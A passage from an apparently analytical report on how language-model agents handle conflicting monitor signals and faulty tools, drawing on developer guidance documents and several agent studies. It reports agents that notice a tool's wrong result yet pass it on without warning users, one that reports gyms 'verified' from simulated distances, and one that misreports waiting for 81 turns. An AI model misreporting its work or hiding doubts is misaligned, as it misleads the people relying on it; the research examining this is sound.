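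The pessimistic agent's advantage is with unlisted risks. Its set of models is so broad that for any event that has never happened, it includes a twin of the real world in which the event is followed by zero reward forever. No observation can rule the twin out before the event happens. If β is close enough to 1, the twin stays among the models the agent considers, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or lets a mentor, such as a trusted person, choose the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent is never the first to cause the event is at least

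1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability the agent gave to the true model at the start, and c is the twin's probability divided by the true model's. They also prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the chance of its asking the mentor falls to zero.

The guarantee assumes that the true model is somewhere in the agent's set, and it can require extreme pessimism. If c × w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β of 0.99999999. Computing the agent's choices is infeasible except with very simple sets of models. The guarantee also covers only events that a program could identify from the agent's own record of actions and observations, which is a problem for an agent with faulty monitors. It can cover "deleting a database after seeing a 25% size gap", but not "deleting a database when the copy is incomplete" if the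 record would look the same with a complete copy.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) takes a non-Bayesian approach to an agent that either acts or asks a mentor at each step. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities. Small risks therefore compound quickly, and an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

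They assume "local generalization", meaning that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Even so, their first result is that an agent that asks about a smaller and smaller share of its steps is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent predict the right action in the next. An agent that seldom asks has no advice for most regions and has to guess.

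The positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that standard methods can learn. The agent then usually follows a policy that has matched the mentor's past answers. It asks the mentor at random times, and also whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. As the run gets longer, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

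The run length this requires depends on n, the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. The limit on the number of questions in T steps grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit for a million steps is about 100,000 questions if n is 1 and about 720,000 if n is 10. Describing the text an agent reads would take far more than ten measurements, so the guarantee is very weak in practice.

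Local generalization is also doubtful when monitors are wrong. "Copy completed, 80 GB" and "copy completed, 60 GB" differ by one character but may call for opposite actions, so the method works only if the agent's similarity measure treats them as far apart. Plaut and colleagues leave open the case in which an action permanently changes the situations the agent will face later, which is common in real work.

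Both models compare the agent with its mentor and assume that the mentor's answers don't get worse because of how many questions the agent asks or how it asks them. Flight 447 and the arithmetic of alarm fatigue suggest that both can make people's answers worse.

### What to tell the person

When Cruise's staff briefed regulators and city officials after the San Francisco crash, more than 100 employees already knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In a report included in Cruise's filing, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm the company hired, found that the staff intended to disclose this by playing a video and letting it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permit for driverless cars,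 partly on the ground that Cruise had left out the dragging. The law firm didn't interview the regulators, so its account of the meetings rests mainly on Cruise's employees and documents.

An agent that attaches a 3,000-line log and writes "migration paused, see details" makes the same mistake. The 60 GB figure is in the log, but a busy person may not find it. A good report states both conflicting signals, starting with the one that suggests a problem. It lists what the agent checked and how, so the reader can judge whether the checks were independent. It also states which actions the agent has put on hold, the downsides of waiting, and what will happen if nobody answers.

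For the database, the whole message could be: "The copying tool reported success, but the new database is 60 GB and the old one is 80 GB. The two connections lead to different servers. Row counts match in 39 of 40 tables, but the orders table is missing 212,000 rows. The deletion of the old database is on hold, which costs about $1,000 a day. May I copy the orders table again? If you don't reply, the deletion will stay on hold."

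## What AI developers ask of their models when signals conflict

Developers can make some of these choices before an agent starts work. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and train the models towards it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, first published in this form in January 2026, is written mainly for Claude. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and the eighth on October 29, 2026. Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as described, so the documents are much better evidence of what the developers want than of what an agent will do. A later section covers whether Claude models followed this guidance.

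### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic expects Claude to meet obstacles during long tasks, such as a failed test, a refused permission or a confirmation step that causes a delay. It asks Claude to guard against "motivated reasoning" (the constitution's term) at these points, so that Claude doesn't read evidence selectively in favour of carrying on. Claude should be especially careful before concluding that a situation isn't real or that a safeguard doesn't apply. It should consider what would be at stake if the situation were real, and lean towards caution. Claude may also report that it can't see a way to do the task as specified, which Anthropic much prefers to getting around a safeguard.

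In the database example, nothing blocks the agent from deleting the old copy. The 60 GB figure becomes an obstacle only if the agent takes it seriously, so biased reasoning can lead the agent to dismiss it before recognising any obstacle. Dead rows are a common reason for a database to shrink, but that explanation also lets the agent finish. An agent following the constitution would see that convenience as a reason to test the explanation, for instance by counting rows.

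In another passage, which seems to point the other way, Anthropic says Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty. A size gap that leaves a 16% chance of a failed copy is hardly clear evidence. But Anthropic also asks for special caution about destructive actions, and thinks a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. The two passages are compatible if the agent trusts the tool enough to carry on with the rest of the migration, but not enough to delete the old database.

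Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. It suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone its question and keep working in the meantime, or make clear, reversible choices. Renaming the old database would be one such choice.

The constitution also says that if another AI agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved. Claude should check important approvals against other information, particularly when the action is irrevocable. So if a coordinating agent writes "the customer has approved the deletion", Claude should treat that message like a monitor's reading, which could be wrong.

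Anthropic expects Claude's final report to meet the standard of a conscientious professional, who is honest about what they did and didn't do, how confident they are, and any mistakes they made. An agent that moved 39 of 40 tables and reported the migration complete would fall short of that standard, even if every tool call had succeeded.

### What OpenAI asks of GPT

The Model Spec is closer to a rulebook. Each principle has one of five levels of authority. Nothing in a conversation can override a principle at the highest level, Root, but context alone can override one at the lowest, Guideline. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), compares the October version with the August one. A revised principle requires GPT to have explicit and specific permission for any side effect that would burden the user much more than the request naturally implies or harm other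 people beyond what social norms accept.

The company asked for the deletion itself, but losing a quarter of the customer records would be a side effect, and the instruction to "move the records and delete the old copy" clearly doesn't permit that. The principle therefore gives the agent a good reason to ask. It is less clear how the principle applies to a side effect with only a 16% chance of happening.

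OpenAI also moved this principle from Root to the User level, so a user can explicitly switch it off. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) regrets the move in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, though the article includes an AI model's assessment that it changed nothing in practice. A user who writes "delete the old copy even if the new one is smaller" has accepted the risk. "Don't bother me with questions" is harder to interpret, because the user probably wrote it without knowing about the gap.

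For cases like that, OpenAI wants GPT to look beyond the literal words to what the person is trying to achieve, and to check whether the person might not endorse the request on reflection. In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once asked GPT to prevent impulsive orders of sweets now asks for a lava cake. OpenAI counts both ordering it immediately and flatly refusing as violations. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little. The database owner also has two wishes that may conflict, to keep every record and to delete the old copy, and a short question would show which comes first.

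The request to delete also depends on the premise that the new copy is complete. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that the August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October version defines honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

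In an older version of the Spec, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) advised models to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. The 60 GB figure easily passes that test, but an odd timestamp in an unrelated log usually doesn't, so the test also helps limit alarm fatigue.

A new Root-level principle on human oversight requires GPT to accept that its judgement can be wrong even when it is confident, and to obey a legitimate order to pause or stop. It must not hide relevant information from the people responsible for it. If the agent is sure that dead rows explain the gap but an authorised person tells it to wait, it has to wait. It also must not leave the 60 GB figure out of a report to keep people from interrupting the deletion.

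### When the instructions describe a test

Suppose the agent's instructions say of a database, "This is a test copy and no customer uses it", but one table contains orders from ten minutes ago. Anthropic advises Claude to be careful about concluding that the database isn't real and to think about the stakes if it is. Claude still has to judge which is true, but the advice strongly favours caution.

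OpenAI mostly doesn't leave this question to the model. A Root-level rule requires GPT to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task is described as a simulation or looks like one. According to 日本時事新聞, the reason is that developers can measure a model's safety properly only if it behaves the same way in training, in tests and in real use. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the principle mentions only side effects, since the direct effects must be real too. The objection matters here because the deletion is a direct effect.

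Under the cost rule from the previous section, deleting the database has an expected loss of about $15,800 if it is real, compared with $1,000 for a pause. An agent that is 99% sure it is in a test would put the expected loss of deleting at only $158 and delete. Pausing is better once the chance that the database is real exceeds about 6%. If agents that feel 99% sure are right only 90% of the time, the true expected loss is $1,580 and deleting is a mistake. OpenAI's principle protects against this kind of overconfidence because it doesn't use the agent's estimate, but it also leads to some needless caution when the agent really is in a test.

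The exception for explicit instructions is a weak point, because an instruction to disregard side effects can go out of date like any other, for example when someone connects the agent to the live system.

### How much checking is enough

In the database case, the two documents lead to much the same behaviour. The agent delays the deletion, looks for better evidence or asks, and mentions the gap. Both also agree that if a person reads the warning and still wants the old copy deleted, the agent can object but the person decides.

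Neither document gives a probability of failure at which an agent should stop, or a number of checks after which it may go ahead. An agent whose row counts match would have to decide whether that one check is enough. Anthropic warns against destructive mistakes, but also lists unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks among the faults of an overcautious model. An agent deciding whether to run a second check could reasonably cite either warning.

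The documents also give no method for telling whether several monitors' reports come from the same source. An agent could follow either document in good faith, collect three reports that all come from the copying tool, and believe it had been careful.

Worked examples could fill some of these gaps, but Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new ones in the Model Spec, so readers learn little from them about difficult cases. The lava cake example is arguably one of these, since asking takes a few seconds and the delay harms nobody. A more useful example would be one where asking costs $1,000 and the monitor is probably right.

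It is partly reasonable that OpenAI and Anthropic don't specify how much an agent should check, because the right amount depends on losses they can't know. The company that owns the database can estimate those losses and put a threshold in the agent's instructions. Developers also have little independent guidance on writing model specs, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026), which identifies eight open problems.

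### Judgement or fixed rules

Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. Anthropic does have a few absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints, such as the one against helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Deleting a customer's database isn't one of them, so Claude has to use judgement there. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models also need judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

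Anthropic concedes in its constitution that rules are more transparent and predictable than judgement, make violations easier to identify, and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. For example, a tester can check how often an agent breaks the rule "never delete a database until the row counts match in every table" by setting up 1,000 migrations, removing some rows from half of them, and counting the violations. Testing "use good judgement about deletions" requires someone to decide what good judgement would have been in each case. OpenAI has built a set of tests for the Model Spec as a whole and reports that GPT-5 and later models follow the spec more consistently than earlier ones.

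Rules also leave less room for rationalisation. The agent's estimate of $15,800 assumed that 3% of sound copies show such a size gap and that losing the records would cost $100,000. The rule about row counts uses neither number. An agent inclined to finish might recall that databases often shrink and raise the 3% to 30%. It might then suppose that the company could rebuild half of the lost records from emails and invoices, and halve the loss to $50,000. Neither guess is absurd, but together they cut the expected loss to about $920, just under the cost of a pause, so the agent deletes the database. Someone reading the calculation afterwards couldn't easily tell whether the agent had reasoned honestly.

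The argument for judgement is that the rule can fail in several ways. If customers are already placing orders in the new database, the counts will never match, and an agent that follows the rule will never finish. If the copy has every row but garbled addresses, the counts match and the rule permits the deletion. The counts also match if both of the agent's connections lead to the old server. A developer can add a clause for each failure once it is discovered, but an agent that understands why it is counting rows has a chance of handling a case the developer hasn't foreseen. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's post introducing the document, makes this argument for explaining reasons to a model instead of only giving it instructions.

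Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from following a rule where it serves no purpose. In its example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when people discuss their feelings might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person. An agent trained to ask before every deletion could similarly learn to ask as a way to shift blame, and its needless questions would add to alarm fatigue.

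OpenAI's main published argument for its approach is about moral judgement. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a serious concern, but it has little bearing on factual judgements such as whether 60 GB is too small.

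A LessWrong commenter on *Claude's new constitution* relayed the view that a model trained to have long-term goals can more easily conclude that it should get around human oversight for the greater good. The commenter doubted that this distinguishes the two companies, because a model that doesn't get such goals from training will get them from its instructions. The database agent, for example, gets its goal of finishing the migration from the user's request, and that goal is enough to make dead rows an attractive explanation, whichever company trained the model.

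*Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a specification of about a page. It starts with a few firm prohibitions on deception, followed by general principles such as to "err on the side of caution" and not to rationalise. An agent can check whether it has lied more easily than whether it is rationalising, because a successful rationalisation feels like ordinary reasoning.

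Anthropic's constitution describes rules as most suitable when errors are very serious or when individual judgement may not be robust enough. Deleting what may be the only copy of a company's records meets both conditions, which suggests using a fixed rule there. The action itself should trigger the rule, as in "before deleting any database, count the rows over connections you have verified, and ask a person if the counts differ". A rule that begins "if you suspect a problem" works only for an agent that has already noticed one. After a mismatch, the agent still needs judgement to work out whether rows are missing or new orders have arrived, and a person can check its reasoning while the old database still exists.

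## What language-model agents do when a tool returns a wrong result

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how an agent should treat a doubtful result. To find out what agents do, researchers break a tool on purpose and give an agent a task that depends on it. They know the right answer, so they can count how often the agent passes on the tool's wrong answer.

### A broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models notice a calculator's errors the way people can. Someone multiplying 120 by 131 may not know the answer but expects a number above 10,000 that ends in zero, so a display of 157 looks wrong. The study gave five models 300 generated problems like 9 × (20 + 7), along with the output of a supposed calculator. The output was wrong in one of three ways. If the answer was 25, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25, always without an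 error message.

When a calculator gave wrong answers, language models' accuracy fell far below what they achieved with no calculator, by up to 47%. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were exceptions when only the sign was wrong.

When the models reasoned step by step, warning them that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asking them to verify the output raised GPT-3.5's score from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. So GPT-3.5 could do much of the checking but often didn't unless someone suggested it. The test was fairly easy, because the model had only one result to judge and didn't have to keep track of a longer task.

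### False results from three tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models as agents that make their own tool calls. The tools were a web search, a sub-agent (a second model that does part of the job) and a code executor, which runs programs the agent writes.

In the search test, agents answered 418 factual questions by writing their own search queries. Another model rewrote the search results so that a false answer fitted naturally into the text. For a question asking who the chancellor of Germany is, the results might name Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. In separate runs, the results contained an unrelated answer, such as "11", or an invented name, such as "Teslan Fengrave".

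In the sub-agent test, agents had to summarise three documents they never saw, but they could request a five-sentence summary of each. Yang and colleagues replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. The false summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer design behind today's language models, described a Transformer that used convolution, an older technique, instead of attention.

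The code test had 300 arithmetic problems. The agent's program ran correctly, but the experimenters then multiplied or divided every number in its output by a factor between 1.01 and 2. They also flipped the sign in half of the problems. One problem asked for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is about 7.047. If the experimenters multiplied that by 1.3, the agent would read 9.161.

The adoption rate is how often an agent repeats the planted result in its final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the agent answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models for plausible false results.

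| Tool | Correct answers without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

When the code executor returned a wrong number, the rate at which models adopted it ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer 30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the problems without the tool, yet on those problems it still gave the planted number 60.2% of the time. Muse Glimmer 30B's low rate did not extend to search, where it adopted 67.7% of the false answers.

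Agents caught crude errors more often than subtle ones. They adopted unrelated search answers, such as "11", in 12.6% of cases and invented answers in 36.9%, perhaps because an invented name is at least the right type of answer. In the code test, they adopted 56.3% of the false numbers with the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign.

An error in one step can also cause an error in the next. In 54 further problems, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They got about 98% right with working tools, but when both tools returned false results, accuracy fell to 26% with the sub-agent and 20% with web search.

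Most of the 14 models were small or cheap, so Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on 90 questions with four stronger ones (Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5). Adoption rates were between 48.9% and 59.3%, and override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%. These models did better than the average of the 14 but still changed at least a third of the answers they had right. The estimates are rough because each model had only one attempt without the tool. For Sonnet 5, the 95% interval for the override rate runs from 14% to 55%. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

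### When trusting the tool is reasonable

An agent searches the web because its own memory may be wrong or out of date, so siding with the search results is often sensible. Suppose the agent's memory is right 80% of the time, the search is right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the two main possibilities are:

search right, memory wrong: 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.196

search wrong, memory right: 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016

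The search is about 12 times as likely to be the one that is right, so without further checks, an agent's best choice is always to side with it. An agent that did this in Yang and colleagues' experiment would have an adoption rate of 100%, because the rate counts only cases where the tool returned the planted answer.

The override rate partly answers this objection. It excludes questions where the agent had no better answer of its own, so it shows that agents lost correct answers they could have given. But the researchers used an answer key to identify which questions to exclude, and the agent doesn't have one. The agent can at best judge how reliable its memory tends to be, and on the search questions the average model was right only a little more than half the time.

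The override rate is least informative when an agent can guess the answer. In a follow-up test, agents answered four-option questions about long documents that only the sub-agent had read, and the override rate was 91.9%. The experiment counted a question as one the agent could answer if it got at least two of three attempts right, which random guessing would achieve on about 16% of the questions. Relying on the sub-agent was reasonable in this test because the agents had not read the documents themselves.

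The objection is also reasonable for arithmetic. A code executor almost never gets a logarithm wrong, so a model that is right 94% of the time has good reason to prefer the executor's answer. For arithmetic, agents were also instructed to "use the tool to solve the problem", whereas for search they were only told that a search tool was available.

When six models received the same false numbers in the user's message instead of from the code executor, their override rate fell from 39.4% to 0.2%. The two versions differed in other ways, and it can be sensible to trust an executor more than a person's arithmetic. Still, the result shows that the models could solve these problems and reject a wrong number. False search results had much the same effect whether they came from the tool or the user.

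Trusting search results over memory is harder to defend for facts that never change, since a model's memory of them can't be out of date. The search override rate for these facts was still 53.9%. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey that reached space without orbiting, after reading false search results.

The clearest mistakes are those where an agent trusts a result that can't be right, however reliable the tool usually is, such as a search result that gives "11" as the chancellor of Germany. The override rate was 6.6% for unrelated answers like that, compared with 56.4% for plausible ones. For arithmetic results that were wrong by a factor of more than 2, it was 22.7%. Indefensible trust was therefore less common than the main figures suggest, but a model that can do the sum and still reports a number several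 times too large has made a serious error.

### Doubts that never reach the user

An agent that sides with the tool after noticing a conflict can still tell the user about it. In the search and code tests, the final answer contained a warning in only 4.2% of the runs that ended with the planted result. Muse warned users in about half of its search runs of this kind. Excluding Muse, the rate was 1.5%.

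Some agents clearly saw that something was wrong but didn't warn the user. Yang and colleagues examined the code runs in which two Qwen models, which write out their reasoning in full, gave the planted number. The smaller model mentioned a conflict in 88% of 355 runs and wrote down the correct value in 73%, but never warned the user in its final answer. The larger model mentioned a conflict in 96% of 173 runs, wrote down the correct value in 64%, and warned the user in 12 runs.

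These percentages may be inaccurate. Another language model did the labelling, and it counted a mention of the correct value even if the agent didn't endorse it. It also counted remarks about rounding and formatting as conflicts. GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning. The GPT summaries mentioned a conflict in just 4% and 14% of the code runs, either because those models doubted the tool less or because the summaries omitted their doubts. Similarly, models working on Kawada and Kellis's logic problems often used an answer they had rejected when asked to check it.

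The agents' attempts to check may also have misled them. Nearly every model made more tool calls when the code executor was faulty. But the experimenters multiplied results by the same factor throughout a problem, so an agent that ran its program again got the same wrong number, which looked like confirmation. The agent could have exposed the fault by printing a sum it already knew, such as 2 + 2, which the executor would give as 5.2 with a factor of 1.3.

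The agents' false answers resemble the cases described earlier in which agents told customers that failed jobs were done. Here, though, the agent has sometimes written the correct answer a few lines above the wrong one. A later section covers the remedies Yang and colleagues tried.

### Recovery when the tool starts working again

A search engine that keeps returning the same false answer is a severe test, but many real tools fail once and then work again. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment on such one-time failures. The experimenters took runs in which an agent had correctly answered a multi-step question, replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with tools that worked correctly. They produced 3,175 altered runs with three models and six types of change.

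The agent still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs that were judged. In 54.8%, it did so without explicitly acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Depending on the conditions, GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually failed to notice wrong evidence that was fluently written.

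The recovery figure is probably too high for agents in general, because the test used only questions the agent had already answered correctly. A correct final answer also doesn't show that the agent recognised the error, since later results may have led it back to the right answer. Missing the error does little harm on a general-knowledge question, but an agent moving customer records could delete the old database before it receives a correct result.

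In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared brief and lasting faults by changing only what the agent's search tool returned. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| What the search tool returned | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Correct evidence | 44.8 |
| Misleading evidence early on, correct evidence later | 39.1 |
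| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Plausible but wrong evidence every time | 9.5 |
| Text from the wrong pages every time | 4.7 |

The agent lost less than 6 points after an early error when correct evidence followed. It did much worse with evidence that was always misleading than with no evidence. The same was true of an agent with a calculator and of GPT-4o, which scored 65.8 with correct evidence, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with text from the wrong pages.

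These scores also give a rough idea of how unreliable a tool has to be before an agent is better off without it. Suppose the tool is misleading throughout a share m of runs and correct throughout the rest. Using it then gives Qwen2.5-7B an average score of

44.8 × (1 − m) + 4.7 × m

which equals 22.3 when m is about 56%. For GPT-4o the break-even point is about 21%, because it knows more by itself and gains less from a working tool. A company would probably replace a search tool long before it misled agents in a fifth of their runs. Using the tool is therefore usually the right policy, and the losses come from the agent's failure to recognise the runs in which it is misleading.

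Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how well six models recovered from tool faults in 24 multi-step tasks that involved making changes in simulated systems, such as managing files, trading shares or booking travel. One tool call went wrong in each faulty run. Some faults produced an error message, while in silent faults the tool returned a value of the right type but with the wrong content, such as a list missing one item.

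Kraishan counted a run as recovered if the simulated system ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. Agents' behavior varies between runs, so two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a silent fault matched 60.4% of the time, which is within normal variation. Only the complete loss of a tool clearly reduced matching, to 39.9%.

### Why the results differ

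The 56.4% override rate and the 87.5% recovery rate can both be accurate because the studies tested different situations. Yang and colleagues planted the same false answer in every search on a question, while the agents in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* could find correct evidence after one bad result. This difference seems to have a large effect, since the same small model in Zhang and colleagues' table scored 39.1 or 9.5, depending mainly on whether it ever received correct evidence.

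Results also depend on what a study counts as recovery. Kraishan judged recovery by the final state of the simulated system, and the silent fault changed only what the agent read, not the system itself. If a tool reported the wrong amount of fuel in a car and the agent repeated it to the user, the car's simulated state would be unchanged and the run could still count as recovered. Yang and colleagues would have counted the wrong number as adopted.

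Planted errors also tend to affect the exact detail the agent is asked about, which natural errors often don't. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions about images using tools such as object detectors and text readers. When a tool made a natural mistake and the agent had the right answer beforehand, the agent switched to a wrong one in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). This figure is approximate because two rounds of automatic labelling disagreed on 35% of the cases.

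Liu and colleagues then showed the model an image containing a certain object, together with a false report that the detector had not found it. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.99 that the object was visible when the report was correct and 0.14 when it was false. Telling the model to distrust reports that contradicted the image raised the probability only to 0.46.

Warnings have had mixed results. A warning in Sun and colleagues' calculator test helped several models a great deal. Kraishan told two Claude models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected, and found no clear change in how often they noticed faults. Kraishan thinks the likely reason is that the calculator test asked a model to judge one output, while these agents had to spot an anomaly in the middle of a longer plan. The two studies also used different models, so comparing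 them can't show whether this explanation is right.

### Failing to notice and failing to act

Kraishan measured noticing, changing the plan and recovering separately, because a test that records only the final answer can't show whether an agent never questioned a wrong value or questioned it and carried on anyway. In the first case the agent needs help noticing conflicts, and in the second it needs something to stop it from acting.

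Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a silent fault. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free runs in which the tool call had worked. If they would have reported a problem in the same share of silent-fault runs even without the fault, they detected only about 44% of the silent faults.

The false alarms also make an agent's complaint weaker evidence that a result is wrong. An agent is about 2.2 times as likely to complain about a wrong result as about a correct one (58.8% versus 26.8%). If 2% of results are silently wrong, a complaint raises the chance that a particular result is wrong to only about 4%.

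Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, with non-reasoning models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often, but changed their next action after a fault 10.4 points more often, and recovered at about the same rate. Part of the gap in noticing may come from the measurement, because an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted fewer false results with each of the three tools.

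Agents that noticed a fault didn't reliably recover from it either. For faults of the same type, agents that noticed recovered somewhat more often, but the link was no longer statistically clear after Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for ignored evidence in failures that nobody had introduced on purpose. They describe a published run in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply, although the evidence of its mistake had appeared on its screen twice.

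The study's main data were 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent received the evidence but didn't act on it. The agent never mentioned the evidence in 41 of those runs, and acknowledged it but carried on as before in the other 19. In one of the 19, an agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

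Judging by what the agents wrote, they failed to notice a problem about twice as often as they failed to act on one. In 34 of the 95 runs, agents responded to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but they never fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next step but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

Claude did all of this labelling, with a separate copy reading each run in full and filling in a detailed form. Wang and colleagues had no human labels to check its judgements about ignored evidence. They could compare its view of where errors began, a different judgement, with earlier human labels of the decisive mistake. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of 88 runs. Claude also knew that each run had failed, and contrary evidence is easier to spot in hindsight.

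A bigger problem with applying the 88% to agents in general is that the sample contains only failures. Suppose agents had contrary evidence in 600 runs, used it and succeeded in 500, and ignored it and failed in the other 100. Of these runs, a collection of failures would include only the 100 in which agents ignored the evidence, even though they had used it five times out of six. The study therefore shows that agents could have avoided many failures with information they already had, but not how often they ignore such information.

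Some of the agents also had less chance to respond. In 55% of one system's 29 runs, a content filter stopped the agents and the surrounding software printed a final answer that none of them had written.

### Overlooking a solution in plain view

Agents also overlook useful information. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) left complete solutions where agents could find them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they put the solution in a file named solution.sh in the agent's working folder. Agents came across the file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened it, ran it or otherwise used it in only 37% to 50%.

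In AppWorld's simulated apps, the help text described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". Agents read this description in over 90% of runs and used the command in under 7%. One model, gpt-oss-120b, read the description in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%.

An agent could have good reasons to leave such a file alone, since using it might be cheating and running an unknown script can be dangerous. Engländer and colleagues counted commands, which don't show whether an agent missed the solution or chose to ignore it. Some of their results suggest inattention. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason more raised its use of the solutions on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. On a set of programming tasks, giving agents a dedicated file editor made them less likely to use the solutions they came across. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with a familiar tool start editing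 without looking around first.

If that is right, the database agent may dismiss the 60 GB figure either because its reasoning is biased or just because the number isn't part of its plan. The agents mostly ignored a ready-made solution, even though using it would have let them finish sooner.

### Information that doesn't determine the action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, examined the internal workings of one small model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a simple grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In three examples, the model had chosen to move in a direction but, when asked, correctly reported that a wall blocked the way.

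Okcu and colleagues studied 3,194 moves, using simple classifiers trained to estimate from the model's internal activity where it believed it was and whether it believed it had the key. They inferred how much it valued each position from the moves it chose. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move minus that of the move the model made, both calculated from its estimated beliefs. Suppose a model puts a 90% chance on the goal being to the right and 10% on the left, and reaching the goal is worth 1. Moving right has an expected value of 0.9 and moving left 0.1, so a model that moves left has a gap of 0.8.

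The average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move immediately to 0.268 when it could reason first, while the estimated beliefs became less precise. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped the model choose moves that fit the information it already had, rather than giving it a clearer picture of the grid.

The measurements are crude, particularly for immediate moves. The inferred values predicted only 29% of immediate moves in new positions, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions, and 45% of moves made with reasoning. Okcu and colleagues also caution that the gap doesn't identify the cause of any particular failure. The model was small and moved on a grid, with no tools and no memory of earlier moves, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that manages databases.

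They also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the text. If larger agents behave similarly, the Qwen models may have written some of their doubts about the code executor after settling on the wrong number.

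## How Claude models read evidence that their test was not a simulation

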